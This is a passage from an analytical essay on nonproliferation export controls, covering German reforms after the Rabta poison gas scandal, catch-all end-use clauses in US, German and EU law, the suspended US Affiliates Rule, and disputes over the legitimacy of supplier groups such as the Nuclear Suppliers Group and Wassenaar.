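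The average number of applications per licensing official fell from over 1,100 a year to about 350, with about 80,000 still arriving annually. Parliament had also approved another 202 licensing posts. Customs investigators gained the power to intercept letters and telephone calls at the first signs that someone was planning an offence, with a judge's order and under parliamentary supervision. Each exporting company had to make a senior manager personally responsible for its compliance. Courts could confiscate all the proceeds of an illegal sale without deducting the company's costs. The government also introduced a catch-all clause for unlisted goods.

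These changes addressed the weaknesses Imhausen had exploited, but most of the figures measure enforcement effort rather than the number of illegal exports stopped. The rise in audits may also depend on what the government counted. Zanders reports about 1,500 customs checks a year before the reform, two-thirds of them on exports, so the figure of 405 presumably covers a narrower kind of audit.

Evasion also continued. Three Germans allegedly bought Siemens control systems through a network of companies between 1990 and 1993 and delivered them to Libya, according to a parliamentary question in the Bundesregierung's *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen* (1996). The suspected destination was another poison gas plant, in tunnels near Tarhuna. Stronger powers may have helped investigators discover the case, but they evidently did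 not deter the people involved.

### Scandal and membership

West Germany was a member of the Australia Group throughout the Rabta project, so membership alone did not produce enforcement. The timing of the reforms suggests that scandal prompted them. The rule of August 1984 followed publicity about Kolb, the proposals of February 1989 followed press reports on Rabta, and the cabinet's 1991 package followed the revelations about Iraq. The government's urgency faded when attention did in late 1989.

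The effect of American pressure on West Germany is hard to separate from the effect of scandal. US officials had raised Imhausen privately in May 1988 and briefed Kohl that November, but the West German authorities did not begin an open audit until publication was imminent. Private pressure could work elsewhere. According to Zanders, the United States used the Australia Group to persuade the Dutch government to stop a local subsidiary of a British firm from building a suspicious pesticide plant in Iran. Swiss and Italian firms then withdrew from talks about the same project. The Dutch had insisted on confidentiality, so scandal played no part in their decision.

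The group also gave the German reformers a list of chemicals to control. A scandal can persuade a parliament to pay for inspectors, but the inspectors still need to know which chemicals to look for. In February 1990 West Germany required export licenses for all 50 precursors on the group's warning list, more than a year before the members agreed to do so together. It also controlled some equipment and biological items before any common list of them existed, because the government thought it could not wait.

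Enforcement was weak outside West Germany too. Zanders found that between 1984 and March 1990 only one firm in any member country lost a court case over such exports. Melchemie, a Dutch trading company, had shipped controlled chemicals to Iraq and paid a fine of 100,000 guilders. Condor II had also drawn on firms in several West European countries. Scandals exposed such failures only after the goods had been shipped.

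### What Rabta produced

In January 1989, American and West German experts agreed that Rabta was not yet producing weapons and that Libya could neither finish the plant nor repair recent damage without foreign help. The BND thought the plant's control system was still missing. The exposure therefore came in time to interfere with production, though too late to stop construction.

Libya nevertheless made mustard gas at Rabta. In March 1990 American and German intelligence sources estimated its output at about 30 tons, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*. Conflicting reports suggested the plant was running at about half capacity and that Libya was struggling to make chemical artillery shells. The BND told the Americans that the Libyans had used makeshift methods that badly corroded the equipment, and it doubted they could make nerve agents. On 14 March the Libyans claimed that a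 fire had destroyed the plant.

When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared nearly 25 metric tons of mustard agent and 1,390 metric tons of precursors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya*. World Politics Review's *Coalition Must Act on Libyan Chemical Weapons* gives slightly lower figures and adds that Libya declared 3,563 empty aerial bombs. The 25 tons of mustard agent is close to the 1990 intelligence estimate, though a declared stockpile is not a full record of production.

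Libya's declared stock was very small for a plant of Rabta's supposed size. In the early 1990s analysts estimated that the plant could make 10,000 pounds of agent a day, enough to produce that stock in less than a week. The estimate may have been far too high, but the makeshift methods and the corrosion suggest that losing foreign engineers and parts after January 1989 also limited production, even though Libya already had the building and the design.

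## Controlling unlisted goods by their end use

In 1976, British officials suspected that Pakistan wanted unlisted inverters for a centrifuge plant, but they lacked the legal power to intervene. A catch-all control would have given them that power, because it lets a government act on a buyer's intended use without first amending its list or persuading other suppliers to amend theirs.

Buyers have found several ways around lists. In its 1992 report on export controls, the Bundesregierung wrote that they had long been splitting orders into smaller items that the international lists did not cover. Rietz (2002), in *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium*, adds that they often order something slightly different from the listed product and convert it at great expense. (He is a German lawyer who defended exporters accused of supplying Iraq's centrifuge programme.)

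### What triggers the licence requirement

A catch-all control has four parts, which are the prohibited end use, the mental test, the government's notice and the burden of inquiry.

The prohibited end use is the activity the government wants to keep the item out of. American rules have separate clauses for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological uses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses US dual-use exports. The nuclear clause, in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, covers work on nuclear explosives and on many facilities outside international safeguards. It also covers enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, even if inspectors have access to them.

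The mental test concerns what the exporter knew. Under the American definition, as quoted by the law firm MassPoint PLLC, knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness if an exporter wilfully avoids the facts.

The government can also settle whether a sale needs a licence by notifying the exporter. Under the American nuclear clause, BIS may tell a firm that a particular sale needs one because of an unacceptable risk. If BIS gives this notice orally, it must confirm it in writing within two working days.

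BIS's guidance for exporters, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, lets a firm rely on what a customer says unless there are "red flags", such as a buyer who offers cash for a very expensive machine or a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Once a red flag appears, the firm has to investigate. Firms must not tell their sales staff to avoid discussing end uses, and an employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

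A list control depends on what the item is, an embargo on where it is going, and a blacklist on who is buying it. A catch-all control can depend on what the exporter knows. Two firms could ship identical parts to the same buyer, and only the firm that knew about the weapons programme would have broken the law.

The main American blacklist, the Entity List, began in February 1997 as a response to nuclear proliferation. A committee of officials from several departments can add a buyer by majority vote if specific facts support the decision, but must vote unanimously to remove one. In effect, a listing alerts all exporters to a buyer at once, while a notice reaches only a single firm. The buyer also learns of the listing, however, and can then order under another name.

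### One bearing under three sets of rules

Suppose a centrifuge builder could also use a small bearing that a firm makes for high-speed textile spindles. The firm first needs to be sure that the bearing is unlisted, because courts may read a list broadly. Rietz describes a German exporter who sent thin aluminium-alloy tubes to A. Q. Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. These tubes, called scoops, draw enriched gas out of a centrifuge. They were still straight and had to be bent to fit, so the defence argued that they were not yet the listed part. In July 1998 a Stuttgart court rejected this argument because someone could easily bend them by hand, and sentenced the exporter to prison.

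In another case, Germany's Federal Court ruled that 0.8 grams of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons, fell under the country's weapons list. The exporter had reasoned that a hydrogen bomb needed about 100 grams, but the court answered that the buyer could get more from other sources. Such rulings make it harder to evade a list by splitting an order or leaving a part unfinished, but they do not help control unlisted goods such as ordinary bearings.

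The table compares the American nuclear clause, the German clause as the Bundesregierung summarised it in 1992, and Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021), which German exporters now follow. The comparison applies to a buyer whose country was on Germany's list of sensitive countries subject to stricter controls, and is neither exempt from the American clause nor under an arms embargo.

| What the firm learns | US nuclear clause | German clause, 1992 | EU regulation |
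|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| The buyer will not name the user and gives a freight forwarder as the destination | The firm must investigate before selling | No licence | Licence only if national law covers suspicion |
| The bearings are for a bomb programme | Licence | Licence | The firm tells the authorities, who decide |
| The bearings are for an enrichment plant under international inspection | Licence | No licence | No licence, unless officials warn of a weapons use |
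| The bearings are for machines in an artillery factory | Not covered, though other US rules may apply | Licence | No licence |
| Officials warn that the bearings may be for a bomb programme | Licence | Licence if the warning gives the firm knowledge | Licence |

The second row matters most in practice, because a careful buyer will hide a weapons use. An American firm that cannot explain the red flags should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. If it goes ahead, officials may conclude that it knew about the weapons use. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, each member state may choose whether to require a licence when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a weapons use, so the same order can need a licence in one EU country and not in another.

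In the fourth row, the American rule is broader because its list of prohibited activities includes enrichment under inspection. The EU text refers to nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices, so a firm that knows only about an inspected civilian plant has nothing to report. The difference could matter if the buyer later moves the bearings to a secret plant.

The German clause covered any weapons production, including conventional arms, but only if the exporter knew about it. The EU regulation covers conventional military uses only in limited cases, mainly when the destination is under an arms embargo.

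Officials can still approve the sale of an unlisted good that requires a licence, and they assess it much as they would the sale of a listed item. Under the American nuclear clause, they also consider whether the buyer's country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has all its nuclear facilities under safeguards.

### From national clauses to all four groups

West Germany began tightening its export controls after the Rabta scandal, and by early 1992 reunified Germany had a general clause covering unlisted goods. Officials had to watch about 18 million export consignments a year, and they could not tell what most of the goods were for by looking at them. The list of sensitive countries let officials concentrate on a small part of this trade and showed exporters where to be careful.

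The German government wrote that it had often needed new rules quickly because goods that other countries had failed to stop were about to leave through Frankfurt airport. These included British deliveries for Iraq's "supergun", an enormous cannon, and American deliveries for a Libyan missile project.

In December 1990 the United States announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which introduced licensing for unlisted goods based on their end use. American officials had been unable to stop exports of unlisted goods to Iraq. The German and American reforms came from separate failures, but both governments concluded that adding items to a list would not be enough.

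The European Union included a catch-all clause in its first dual-use regulation, in December 1994, and has kept one in each replacement since. The present regulation has four provisions for unlisted goods:

- Article 4 covers weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.
- Article 5 covers surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.
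- Article 9 lets a member state control further items for reasons of public security or human rights.
- Article 10 lets other member states apply those national controls to their own exporters.

The last two articles depend on the publication of national lists. The European Commission published the first compilation on 20 October 2023, as the University of Liège (2023) reported, and other governments could then start to use the lists. Article 5 also has an unusual procedure for turning single cases into a shared control. If every member state agrees that essentially identical sales of a surveillance item need a licence, the Commission publishes a notice. Member states must then consider proposing the item to the international supplier groups, so an item first controlled under the catch-all may later join the common list.

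The four supplier groups adopted catch-all provisions later than Germany and the United States. The Australia Group did so in 2002, the missile regime and Wassenaar in 2003, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Wassenaar's version was the narrowest, since it concerned military uses in places under an arms embargo. Although a catch-all lets a single government act within days, more than a decade passed between the first national clauses and a common expectation that members would have one.

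### What the clause can do without good intelligence

A common objection to catch-all controls is that they depend on intelligence. This is true of the government's notice, because officials can warn a firm only about a buyer they already suspect. But in the inverter case, British officials already suspected the buyer, and a catch-all would have let them act about two years sooner.

The clause is much weaker against an exporter who lies. Rietz writes that a firm wanting to sell to Iran without permission could declare that the goods will stay in Turkey, a NATO member, and would certainly receive a licence. He concludes that control depends "to a considerable extent on the honesty of the exporter". Rietz made his living from such cases, which is a reason to trust his account of how exporters deceive officials, but not necessarily of how often they do.

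A catch-all control can still support a prosecution after a deception. If investigators find a letter in which the buyer describes the weapons programme, prosecutors can charge the exporter even though the goods were not on a list. But they have to prove what the exporter knew, which is harder than proving that a machine exceeded a technical threshold.

A test based on knowledge also gives firms a reason to avoid learning how their goods will be used. The American rules on wilful avoidance are meant to remove that incentive. The EU's duty to notify the authorities applies when an exporter is "aware" of the prohibited use, so its reach depends largely on how strictly national courts interpret that word. Governments can also share what they know with firms. By 1992 the German government was running an early-warning system that told companies about suspicious purchasing attempts, so that they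 could turn down a buyer before negotiating a contract.

### How often officials use it, and at what cost

Catch-all controls are hard to evaluate because governments publish little about how often these controls stop a sale. The EU regulation provides for an annual report on licensing and enforcement, but according to its preamble, publishing some licensing data could help suppliers outside the EU undercut a refusal.

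Rietz reports that in 2002 Germany's licensing agency was processing about 25,000 applications a year and refusing well under 0.2 per cent, or fewer than 50. He takes the low rate as a sign that companies check carefully before they apply. It could equally mean that nearly all the applications were for harmless sales. The figures also combine listed and unlisted goods, so they don't show how many refusals came from the catch-all clause.

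Even a separate count of refusals would miss two of the clause's effects. A firm may drop a sale as soon as an official telephones, so the licensing office never receives an application. The buyer may also get the part elsewhere, in which case a refusal achieves little. To judge the controls, we would need to know how many notices governments issued, how many sales firms abandoned, and what the buyers did next.

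Honest firms bear part of the burden because the rules can cover almost anything they sell. In the United States, end-use controls extend to goods that are not on the control list, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* explains. A firm that sees no red flags has no general duty to verify what a customer tells it, which limits the work for ordinary sales. But the guidance describes its list of red flags as incomplete, so a firm cannot be sure it has checked enough.

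In October 2004 BIS (2004) proposed a legal safe harbour to protect exporters that took set steps to deal with red flags. BIS also proposed deleting a sentence saying that the guidance does not change or interpret the regulations. That sentence is still there, and the guidance's amendment history shows no change between 1997 and 2013, so BIS evidently did not adopt the deletion. Firms still have to decide for themselves when a suspicious answer has been satisfactorily explained.

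### When the next supplier has heard nothing

Differences between national rules would matter less if a warning in one country bound firms in the others. Inside the EU, a government that requires a licence for an unlisted item must inform the other member states, unless it considers the details too sensitive. The others must give the information "due consideration". If one member state has refused a licence, any other that later receives an application for the same kind of item and the same buyer must examine that refusal. This requirement goes further than the Australia Group's no-undercut rule, which does not cover catch-all refusals.

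The EU procedure still has a gap. A second bearing maker that knows nothing about the buyer does not need to apply for a licence, so officials in its country have no application to compare with the refusal. They would have to warn the firm themselves, using the information from the country that refused the licence. Outside the EU, a buyer can try a country whose officials have not heard about the refusal.

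Unlisted parts are more exposed to this problem than most listed ones, since parts are often left unlisted because many firms make them. The German account of goods passing through Frankfurt is good evidence that shipments got past other governments' controls, but it does not show that buyers chose those suppliers because their laws were weaker. Refusing to export a common bearing may gain very little time anyway.

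### Subsidiaries of listed companies

In September 2025 the United States tried to stop buyers from setting up new companies to avoid the Entity List. Until then, a company's listing did not cover its legally distinct subsidiaries. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions automatically to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. BIS argued that it had been putting too much effort into adding subsidiaries one at a time, while their owners could keep creating more.

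National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds listed companies' stakes together, so it covers a firm owned 30 per cent by one and 20 per cent by another. It also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second firm, which owns half of a third, the third is covered even though the listed company's indirect share is only a quarter. If a listed company controls a firm through board seats while owning less than half of it, the firm is not automatically covered, but BIS treats such ties as a red flag.

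The rule places much more of the work on exporters than the usual catch-all approach does. They must find out who owns their customers, and BIS can hold them liable for a prohibited sale even if they did not know about the ownership. BIS admitted that checking ownership would take longer than checking names against a list, especially where ownership records are not public. But it said firms should already be doing similar checks under US Treasury sanctions, which use the same 50 per cent test.

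The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. Six weeks later, on 10 November, BIS suspended it for a year, and estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that the suspension would mean 245 fewer licence applications, or about one per working day. Official figures for the effect of an end-use or end-user control are rare, but this one is a poor measure of the burden on exporters. It doesn't count the ownership checks they would have to make on many customers who turned out to need no licence, or the sales some would abandon rather than apply.

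Washington agreed to suspend the rule as part of a trade truce, in return for China suspending its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS published an extension to 10 January 2027, the new end date of the truce. The law firm says exporters must still follow a related red flag about ownership during the suspension. BIS's text appears to contradict this, since it marks that red flag as suspended along with the rest of the rule.

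BIS has suspended the rule without withdrawing or revising it, and it will return after 10 January unless the agency acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Because the rule is a national measure, the United States could introduce it without waiting for any supplier group, and could just as easily suspend it in exchange for a concession on minerals. While the rule is suspended, a listed company can again buy through a legally distinct subsidiary, unless BIS has also listed the subsidiary or another control applies to the sale.

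## Whether a suppliers' club may set the rules

The United States bargained with an export control when it suspended its ownership rule in return for access to Chinese minerals. Countries outside the supplier groups have long suspected that controls serve the sellers' interests. They also object that nobody authorised a few dozen exporters to decide what everyone else may buy.

The objection concerns legitimacy, which has at least three parts. Legal authority is a recognised right to make a rule. Fair procedure means that the people a rule affects can learn of it, argue about it and expect the same treatment as others in their position. Acceptance means that those people believe they ought to follow the rule. A rule can have one of these without the others. For example, outsiders may follow a control list because they find it useful, while denying that the suppliers had any right to write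 it for them.

Supplier regimes need some acceptance from outsiders, even if they are judged only by whether they make the world more secure, because outsiders who reject a regime are harder to persuade to refuse the same sales. Some defenders of the regimes think it matters little whether they have the right to set the rules. Ford (2022), who ran non-proliferation policy at the US State Department, argues in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* that supplier regimes have no value in themselves and earn support only by improving security.

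### The critics' argument

The case against the groups has four premises:

1. Countries outside the groups bear much of the cost. They wait longer, pay more or go without equipment for power stations, laboratories and chemical plants.
2. Treaties promised them this technology for peaceful use. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention both give parties a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article XI of the chemical convention is similar.
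3. The exporters make the rules in confidential meetings, and they compete with the industries that the excluded countries are trying to build.
4. A rule has no authority over those who pay for it if they had no part in making it and it takes back something promised to them.

If all four are true, outsiders have no duty to respect the groups' rules, and members should replace them with rules that everyone negotiates.

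The groups can answer the objection about costs by saying that outsiders also receive much of the benefit. Iranian soldiers were the victims of the chemical trade that the Australia Group was formed to stop, although Iran later became one of the group's main critics. Members also say that they refuse few sales, but this is a weaker answer because it leaves out the sales that firms abandon.

The treaty promises come with conditions. Article IV protects peaceful nuclear work only "in conformity with" the treaty's ban on spreading nuclear weapons, and Article III makes safeguards a condition of supply. The biological convention likewise limits its promise with a ban on assistance. None of these treaties obliges a particular firm to fill a particular order. Still, the promise of the fullest possible exchange is hard to reconcile with refusing enrichment technology to a treaty party that has a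 clean inspection record, merely because suppliers want fewer countries to have it.

The charge of secrecy is only partly right. All four groups publish their guidelines and control lists, but they keep their debates and notices of refusal confidential. The suspicion of commercial motives is older than the groups' rules, since French officials raised it in 1974 before they would attend a meeting. In most of the cases so far, though, commercial interests weighed against controls, because a refusal normally costs the seller money. British officials hesitated to stop the inverters partly because British industry would lose the business, and West German firms fought controls for the same reason. The commercial charge is more convincing when a government restricts a product to protect its own technological lead.

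The usual reply to the last premise is that every state may choose what it sells, which is broadly right in law. World trade rules generally forbid bans and quotas on exports, with exceptions for essential security interests, including trade in arms and nuclear material. One government that refuses to sell to a buyer is not governing that buyer, any more than a shop governs a customer it turns away.

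But the reply defends each refusal separately, and the groups exist to coordinate refusals. If every shop in a town agrees to turn the same customer away, the customer has nowhere in town to buy, even though each shopkeeper has only exercised an ordinary right. Joint action therefore needs a better reason than a seller's freedom to choose customers. Preventing the spread of nuclear or chemical weapons is such a reason, and nearly every state has endorsed it by treaty. I think the critics are wrong that exporters need outsiders' permission to refuse a dangerous sale, but their case is much stronger when members treat their lists as standards that outsiders must adopt, or apply their own rules unequally.

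### The exception for India

Supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. On 6 September 2008, at the request of the United States, its members agreed to allow nuclear sales to India for inspected civilian plants, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not accept full-scope safeguards. A meeting in August had failed because several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted conditions, such as an end to the trade if India tested again. They gave way after heavy American lobbying and a statement from India repeating its voluntary moratorium on tests.

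In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to put 14 of the 22 power reactors it had or was building under international inspection. It also agreed to follow the group's guidelines in its own exports. Supporters could reasonably say that inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before, and that decades of refusing to supply India had not stopped its weapons programme.

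The exception is nevertheless hard to defend as a general rule. A country such as Egypt, which had joined the treaty and renounced nuclear weapons, still had to accept full-scope safeguards before it could buy a reactor. India could now buy one while keeping a weapons programme and several reactors closed to inspectors. As a non-party, India had no claim under Article IV. The grievance belonged to states that had accepted the treaty's restrictions partly to gain the access India now received without them. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and did not get it.

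India joined the missile regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. It applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, but members meeting in Seoul that June could not agree to admit it. China insisted that applicants should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This objection rests on a real principle, since the group's members consider treaty membership when they assess a candidate. But France helped found the group 17 years before it joined the treaty, so membership has not been an absolute requirement. China also has a vote in the nuclear group but in none of the three that admitted India.

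India can therefore buy under the group's rules and has promised to follow them, but has no vote on them. Its case supports the critics on fair procedure, since a country's treatment depended heavily on which members backed it. It gives less support to the idea that suppliers always conspire to keep technology to themselves, because several of them were eager to sell in 2008.

### What Resolution 1540 adds

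The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, a few months after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state. The resolution requires governments to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to maintain "appropriate effective" controls on exports of related materials.

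This fills part of the gap in legal authority. A country outside the supplier groups can no longer say that export control is only the groups' concern. The resolution defines related materials partly by referring to "multilateral treaties and arrangements", which indirectly brings in the groups' lists. A government that needs a list will usually find it easier to copy an existing one than to write its own.

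However, the Council did not order governments to adopt the groups' lists, and it left each to decide which controls are appropriate. It gave the groups no power to choose their members or to decide which countries may buy. It also said that the resolution does not alter anyone's rights or obligations under the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, so the argument about Article IV is unchanged.

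The Council also did little about fair procedure. It has 15 members, and the five permanent ones all have nuclear weapons and large export industries. Other governments could speak at an open debate before the vote, where India and several others objected to the Council making general law for states that had not negotiated it. The resolution moved the decision from a club of exporters to a smaller body with more legal power. Nearly all governments have since sent the Council's committee at least one report on what they have done. This is some evidence of acceptance, although a report can describe controls that a government does not enforce.

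Resolution 1540 thus requires every state to control exports but does not give the supplier groups the right to decide how they do it. The resolution is enough to justify a licensing office in a country that never joined a group, but not the refusal of a particular export or an exception like India's.

### The votes on peaceful uses

China took the dispute to the UN General Assembly in 2021, where every member state has a vote but resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. Its resolution was the first on arms control that China had proposed and got adopted there in almost 30 years, according to a China Times report that November, *耿爽：國際安全領域不濫用出口管制 聯大一委通過中方決議*. The head of China's delegation, Geng Shuang, told the Assembly's First Committee that export control mechanisms had begun with good intentions but that members often abused them, at the expense of developing countries.

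The UN General Assembly's record of *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) shows that the full Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The South China Morning Post's *Aukus in sights as UN backs China on peaceful security tech transfers* reports 55 opponents, including the United States, but that figure is probably from the earlier committee vote.

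China's resolution won about 60 per cent of the votes for and against, but its 78 supporters were only about 40 per cent of the UN's 193 members. The opposition was also unusually firm, with 53 votes against. A 2024 resolution on protecting states without nuclear weapons from nuclear threats passed by 117 votes to none, with 62 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that tracks the voting. Governments that disliked that text mostly abstained.

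The Assembly adopted further versions in December 2022 and December 2024, and a fourth on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 万 and 曹 (2026) quote a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the latest text again passed by a high vote. They give no vote count, so his statement does not show whether support has grown since 2021.

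The lists of sponsors suggest steady support with some turnover. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) named 27 sponsors, including China. The United Nations catalogue lists 28 for the 2024 draft. Seven of the original sponsors, including Algeria and Kazakhstan, had left the list, and eight others, including Nigeria, had joined. China, Russia and Belarus, which sponsored both texts, belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Russia is also in two of the other groups. Their complaint is partly about controls that fellow members have adopted, and they cannot claim a non-member's special standing to object to those controls.

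In the 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly expressed concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports for peaceful purposes. It said proliferation concerns were best addressed through universal, non-discriminatory agreements, and that control arrangements should be transparent and inclusive. It did not call for the groups to dissolve, but it urged states to promote peaceful cooperation "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations" and not to maintain restrictions incompatible with the obligations they had undertaken. A member of the Australia Group could accept this and keep refusing licences, since it already considers its controls compatible with the treaties.

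The Assembly went further than the treaties when it recognised an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its rights only to its parties, and only for nuclear energy. A right for all states would include countries that never accepted the treaty's restrictions and cover technologies that no treaty mentions. Governments had good reason to resist this broader right even if they agreed that some controls were excessive.

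The resolutions have led to discussion but no new rules. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it suggested that states might formulate guiding principles. Useful principles would have to define when a restriction is "undue" and who decides. Governments have disagreed about both questions since the 1990s.

### Controls as instruments of rivalry

Critics have long complained that controls meant to stop weapons also hurt trade. They now add that governments use controls to hurt a rival's trade or to extract a concession.

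Governments have fitted export controls to their foreign policy before. Ford recounts that CoCom treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union before 1972. Its members then relaxed the restrictions in stages as the United States sought Chinese help against the Soviet Union, and in 1983 they reclassified China as a "friendly, nonaligned country". Unlike CoCom, today's supplier groups claim to be neutral, so they have more to lose if members use their lists selectively.

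SIPRI, in a 2026 paper on coercive controls, distinguishes export controls from trade sanctions. Export controls traditionally apply to all destinations and aim to prevent dangerous uses, whereas sanctions target a particular state or buyer to change its behaviour. SIPRI warns that both the United States and China have blurred this line. It reports that Washington has used controls on technology as bargaining chips in trade talks, and that China has used controls on critical minerals to answer American tariffs and to punish Japan for its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. (SIPRI is studying Chinese controls with money from the Australian defence department, and Australia runs the Australia Group's informal secretariat.)

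The motives can be hard to separate, as with China's licensing of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for related magnets. In October it announced controls on five more and claimed the right to license some goods made abroad if controlled Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. In November it suspended the October measures as part of the truce that also suspended the American ownership rule, but the April licensing remained in force.

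China said that it was protecting national security and meeting its non-proliferation obligations. The claim had some basis, because missiles, radars and combat aircraft use such magnets, and the licence requirement applied to every destination, as a traditional export control does. But electric cars and wind turbines use the magnets too, and no supplier group had listed the metals. The timing is stronger evidence of retaliation, because the risk that a magnet would end up in a missile did not change when Washington announced tariffs in April or when the two governments made their truce in November.

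The same test counts against the American ownership rule. If subsidiaries of listed companies were diverting goods to weapons programmes, China's agreement to sell minerals did not make them less likely to do so. A government can lift a non-proliferation control without damaging its credibility when the buyer accepts inspection or gives a reliable assurance about end use, but an unrelated trade concession does not make the sale safer.

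Licensing can also give a rival government useful information, even if it approves every application. According to SIPRI, China's controls have given it a much more detailed picture of which foreign companies depend on its products. Applicants have to name the user and describe the use, so a system built to detect weapons programmes can also help a government find the companies it could most easily hurt.

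SIPRI and Ford draw nearly opposite lessons. SIPRI wants governments to keep controls neutral between countries and to consider reviewing China's stalled applications to the three groups it has not joined. Ford recommends more controls based on the destination, and a "competitive focus" against rivals. He limits this to advanced conventional weapons and technology, and thinks that even hostile great powers can share an interest in keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading. But the same ministries, and often the same lists, serve both competition and non-proliferation. An official in a third country who sees a control traded away for minerals may reasonably wonder whether the next request to refuse a sale is really about non-proliferation.

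### Whether compliance has fallen

Weak legitimacy has not measurably reduced compliance so far. SIPRI argues that coercive controls erode the trust that coordination depends on, but it describes this as a risk and does not estimate an effect on licensing or enforcement.

Formal participation in the supplier groups has nevertheless mostly grown. SIPRI notes that India and Mexico were sceptical of the groups before they sought and gained membership, and Albania and Montenegro have recently promised to follow the Australia Group's rules. Pakistan has sponsored China's resolutions, but it bases its national control lists on those of the nuclear, missile and Australia groups, and it applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. Governments can evidently dispute a club's authority while copying its rules, especially if they hope to be admitted.

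The most plausible damage from the Indian exception is China's sale of more power reactors to Pakistan, which became public in the following years. Pakistan did not accept full-scope safeguards. China maintained that it had agreed to the sales before it joined the group in 2004, and the United States disputed this. The exception made it awkward for other members to object on principle. But China had been supplying Pakistan's nuclear industry long before 2008 and had strategic reasons to continue, so it might well have gone ahead without the exception.

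To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare how governments handled similar orders before and after an event such as the Indian exception, and check whether the governments that objected most became more willing to sell what others had refused. This would require the notices of refusal, which the groups keep confidential. Adoption of control lists is easier to observe, but it also depends on a country's industry, its administrative capacity and pressure from trading partners.

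Some harms would not appear in licensing records. China applied to three of the groups in the 2000s, and according to SIPRI it lost interest after members' doubts about its exports stalled the applications. It now sets export controls that go far beyond the groups' lists. Members may have been right to doubt China's record, but keeping China out left them with less influence over a supplier that can now stop factories in their own countries by refusing exports.

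## Controls agreed outside Wassenaar since 2022

China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia has been one from the start, and every change to the control lists needs Russia's consent. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, other members have acted outside the arrangement in two ways. They placed an embargo on Russia that covers even fairly ordinary electronics, which Russia would never have accepted in Wassenaar. Separately, they wrote controls on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other items into their own laws after Russia had kept those items off the common list. Members would normally have adopted this second set of controls by changing Wassenaar's list.

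### One vote in 42

Technical experts work on the wording of a proposed entry before it reaches the annual plenary, where any member can block it. If one does, a government can still control the item under its own law, but there is no common text that all 42 members have promised to apply and that many other countries copy.

SIPRI reports that Russia has used its vote to block additions in all three supplier groups it belongs to, and that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Outsiders cannot check individual vetoes because the debates are confidential. In January 2024 the European Commission referred only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) is more direct and attributes the small number of list changes in 2024 to "the behaviour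 of Russia". It does not name the rejected proposals, so outsiders have to infer them from what members later controlled on their own.

Russia causes only part of the delay. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, adding a technology to the list can take up to three years, and SIPRI says negotiations are often lengthy even without a veto.

The four groups' meetings in 2022 offer a rough comparison. Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes* records that the Australia Group, which Russia has never joined, condemned the invasion and added four marine toxins to its controls. The missile regime agreed only on a few editorial changes and clarifications, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed only on two small technical changes. Neither could agree on a public statement. Wassenaar avoided that problem because its chair issues the statement without needing members'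 consensus.

Russia also held the missile regime's rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine. Most other members stopped working with the Russian chair. The chair still led an official visit to Belarus on 2 and 3 March 2022, about a week after the invasion, and later visited four more countries on the regime's behalf. Switzerland took over as chair at the plenary that October.

CSIS explains that Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, so the other members could remove Russia only by a unanimous decision that included Russia's own vote. Russia is also unlikely to leave, because membership gives it status and lets it block proposals that would harm its interests. Trying to force it out could alienate other members, and CSIS warns that some of them might leave too.

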